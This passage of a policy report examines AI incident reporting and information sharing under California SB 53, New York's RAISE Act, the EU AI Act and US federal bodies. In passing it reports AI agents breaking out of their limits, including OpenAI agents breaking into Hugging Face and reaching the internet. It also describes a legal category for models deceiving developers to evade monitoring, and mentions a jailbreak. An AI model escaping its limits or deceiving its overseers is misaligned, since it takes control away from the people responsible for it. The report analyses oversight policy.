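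ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption, so companies can again meet officials in private. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the sentence of the founding notice that grants it. The complaint may be about a feeling of safety that came from closed meetings and familiar people. Some companies may also have been thinking of a separate 2002 law, which doesn't depend on either council. When companies voluntarily give the department infrastructure information and mark it as protected, that law limits its use in civil lawsuits.

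Companies have better reasons to be wary of the new system. Under CIPAC, each industry chose its own representatives, but now CISA's director can approve or remove them. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that membership shouldn't depend on an administration's favor. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* adds that the notice omits many of the details in CIPAC's charter, such as rules on ethics, meetings and record-keeping. Future bylaws will probably supply them, but until then a company can't tell who will take notes or where the notes will go. The system also expires after two years unless the department renews it.

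ANCHOR-CI matters less for attack data than the dispute suggests, because its purpose is to give the government collective advice. According to CISA's list, meetings held only to pass on information didn't count as advisory work, so they didn't need CIPAC. If the same reasoning applies now, a developer can call officials to warn them about a new attack on AI agents without going through a council, but would need one to help decide what the government should do about such attacks in general.

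### A task force without CISA

The White House has assigned broader AI risks to a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI, runs AIS and was supposed to help create the AI center, but it has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts are concerned the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

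CISA may have little capacity to help. It has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). Trump's nominee to lead the agency, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, was due to appear before a Senate committee on November 19.

At the task force's November 12 meeting, vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed encouraging infrastructure operators to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, relies on a statement by an administration spokesperson.

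In that account, developers would get reporting standards and infrastructure operators would get legal reassurance. The difference may be an accident of wording. If it isn't, a hospital whose AI agent caused an incident could speak freely while the developer of the underlying model could not, and investigators usually need information from both.

EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that task force members discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule or new protection. One of the group's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response, so proposals may follow. The White House can set standards for its own agencies, but it can't stop private lawsuits without Congress, which hasn't yet agreed on a long renewal of the protection in the 2015 Act.

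### What the reporting laws require

California was the first US state to require incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. Its law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only very large and expensive training runs reach. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

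- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

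A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows California's approach, but with a much shorter reporting deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors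 could help find incidents that a developer overlooked or chose not to report.

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on "serious incidents". One covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the other covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, until December 2027 or later.

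| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who else sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Other state bodies and the federal government, if the state decides to pass it on |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | The office is to publish annual reports |
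| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that supplies the system, to a national authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread incident or serious infrastructure disruption | The European Commission and other authorities, under the same duty |

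An event that must be reported under one set of rules may not have to be reported under another. Suppose thieves copy a developer's model on Monday, January 4, 2027, and nobody is hurt. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, it has five days to report the theft as a serious security breach. California requires no report, because the theft of model weights must be reported there only if someone dies or is injured. If the developer instead discovers that day that its model has been deceiving it about something dangerous, it must report this to New York by January 7 and to California by January 19.

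California's definition may also have excluded the most serious agent incident known so far. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody was injured, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. That left only the fourth category, which requires both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents evaded restrictions without deceiving anyone, or that they showed no greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator might disagree, but a company could easily have justified not reporting the incident.

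Near misses mostly fall outside these laws for the same reason. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May without breaking into anything, the team that noticed had no obvious duty to tell a state. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and it protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. An engineer could use these routes without a manager's approval. The bed maker could also send a report about its agent, although the theft of a customer list is far too minor to qualify.

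### Reports that other defenders never see

None of these laws requires the government to pass one developer's report directly to another developer's security team. California exempts the reports from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes identifying details. If a developer reported an attack method in January 2026, the state might not publish even a general description of it for a year, and competitors might be vulnerable the whole time.

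Confidentiality keeps dangerous details from attackers and encourages companies to write frankly, but an agency can keep a report confidential and still warn the people at risk. It could remove the developer's name and send other developers a paragraph about the attack method within a day or two. This would require staff who can recognize which part of a report is urgent, and an emergency-management office may not have them.

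Congress has already tried to create such a route for ordinary cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 ordered CISA to write rules requiring companies to report major incidents within 72 hours. If a report concerns a continuing threat, CISA must immediately look for indicators that it can anonymize and send to others. The law also bars courts from using a report as evidence and lawyers from obtaining it through discovery, though lawyers can still obtain the underlying facts. AI laws could copy both provisions, but the immediate review requires an agency with enough people to read the reports.

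### Do mandates discourage voluntary warnings?

The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that companies will contribute less to a sharing group if a contribution can trigger a legal duty to report. If it is right, laws meant to make reluctant companies report incidents could also discourage other companies from sharing them voluntarily.

Whether warning other companies adds a duty to report depends on when that duty begins. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident after discovering it. If the incident clearly qualifies, the developer has to report it whether or not it warns anyone. A company that receives the warning doesn't have to report the sender's incident, because the law requires developers to report only incidents that involve their own models. It would have to report if the warning led it to discover a qualifying incident of its own.

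The Forum's point is stronger when it is unclear whether the law requires a report. If a developer sends competitors an urgent message about its model and then decides not to report the event, a regulator could use the dated message as evidence that the developer knew the event was serious. Its lawyers may therefore advise against sending the message until they have decided whether the law applies, and by then it may be too late to help anyone.

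The fines alone are probably too small to explain much of the silence. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that California would consider an incident reportable. It expects a 10% chance that the state will find out if it tells nobody, and a 50% chance if it warns five competitors. With a fine of $1 million, warning them raises its expected penalty from $20,000 to $100,000. The extra $80,000 would matter little to a company with revenue of more than $500 million. It would worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, which could follow a discovery even without a reporting law.

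The record of voluntary disclosure suggests that reporting shouldn't be left entirely to companies. Reuters notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies revealed other cases of agents escaping their limits, often weeks or months after the escapes happened. Companies disclosed some escapes only after independent researchers had discovered them. There could be others that no outsider has noticed.

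### Lessons from other industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and found that a single system rarely works well both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. Learning works best when people volunteer information about small failures, and they stop if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two purposes.

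Aviation already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, and its experience is some evidence against the strongest version of the Forum's argument. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, but aviation workers have also sent more than two million reports to NASA's voluntary system. The mandate for serious events evidently hasn't stopped people from admitting to lesser ones, though the FAA gives these workers limited immunity, which AI companies don't have.

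A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to get companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also asked NASA to run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good. Wei and Heim fear that AI developers might behave more like the railroads, since competition makes them reluctant to reveal technical details. Aviation unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions.

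Compulsory reporting can achieve things that voluntary reporting doesn't. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the main US database on the safety of drugs and medical devices because the law requires them to. Wei and Heim also cite a study which found that complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies possibly became more careful, a benefit that doesn't depend on other companies reading the reports.

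The same study shows how much the definition of a reportable breach matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Car manufacturers similarly exploited vague rules by denying that defects were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for those same defects. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers similar room to avoid reporting.

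A lower threshold would catch more incidents, but it could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as the Forum has argued. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm. If AI incidents are similar, a law that covered every near miss would mostly produce reports of events that hurt nobody. Others can learn the most from these events, but an enforcement agency is a poor place to report them. Wei and Heim note that experts agree companies shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses.

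Duplicate rules add to the burden. In ordinary cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements. A large AI developer will soon have to report to at least three states and the EU, each with its own form. The staff who fill in the forms may be those who would otherwise write warnings. Wei and Heim suggest letting companies send a short first notice and add details later, as the EU already does. California's law also allows the state to accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, which would help if the White House's planned standards became such a rule.

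### The case for a fusion center

Reports and warnings from companies leave out what only the government knows. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a "fusion center" for AI threats, where officials and developers would combine their information. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is trying to make a particular toxin but not which AI models it uses. A developer may have seen suspicious questions about the toxin without knowing who asked them. Without the other's information, each might dismiss its own as unimportant.

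Hersman thinks the need is greatest for biological threats. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and agencies have developed ways to exchange information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and developers have no established channel for discussing them with the government. Much of the relevant intelligence is classified, and the 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect a developer that shared its own information. Gold Eagle was designed for software flaws and can't fill this gap.

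Hersman cites similar proposals from two other research groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants one federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with developers. These proposals address a weakness of the reporting laws, under which information flows almost entirely from companies to the government. Developers would have more reason to contribute if they got useful intelligence in return.

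Developers would also have to trust the government with evidence against their own products. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman sees the episode as an argument for regular contact, because the two sides had no agreed facts and had to invent a procedure during the crisis. A developer could instead see it as a reason to avoid contact. Losing its best models for 18 days would probably cost it far more than California's maximum fine. Before telling a fusion center about a new jailbreak, it would want to know whether the same officials could use the information to shut its model down.
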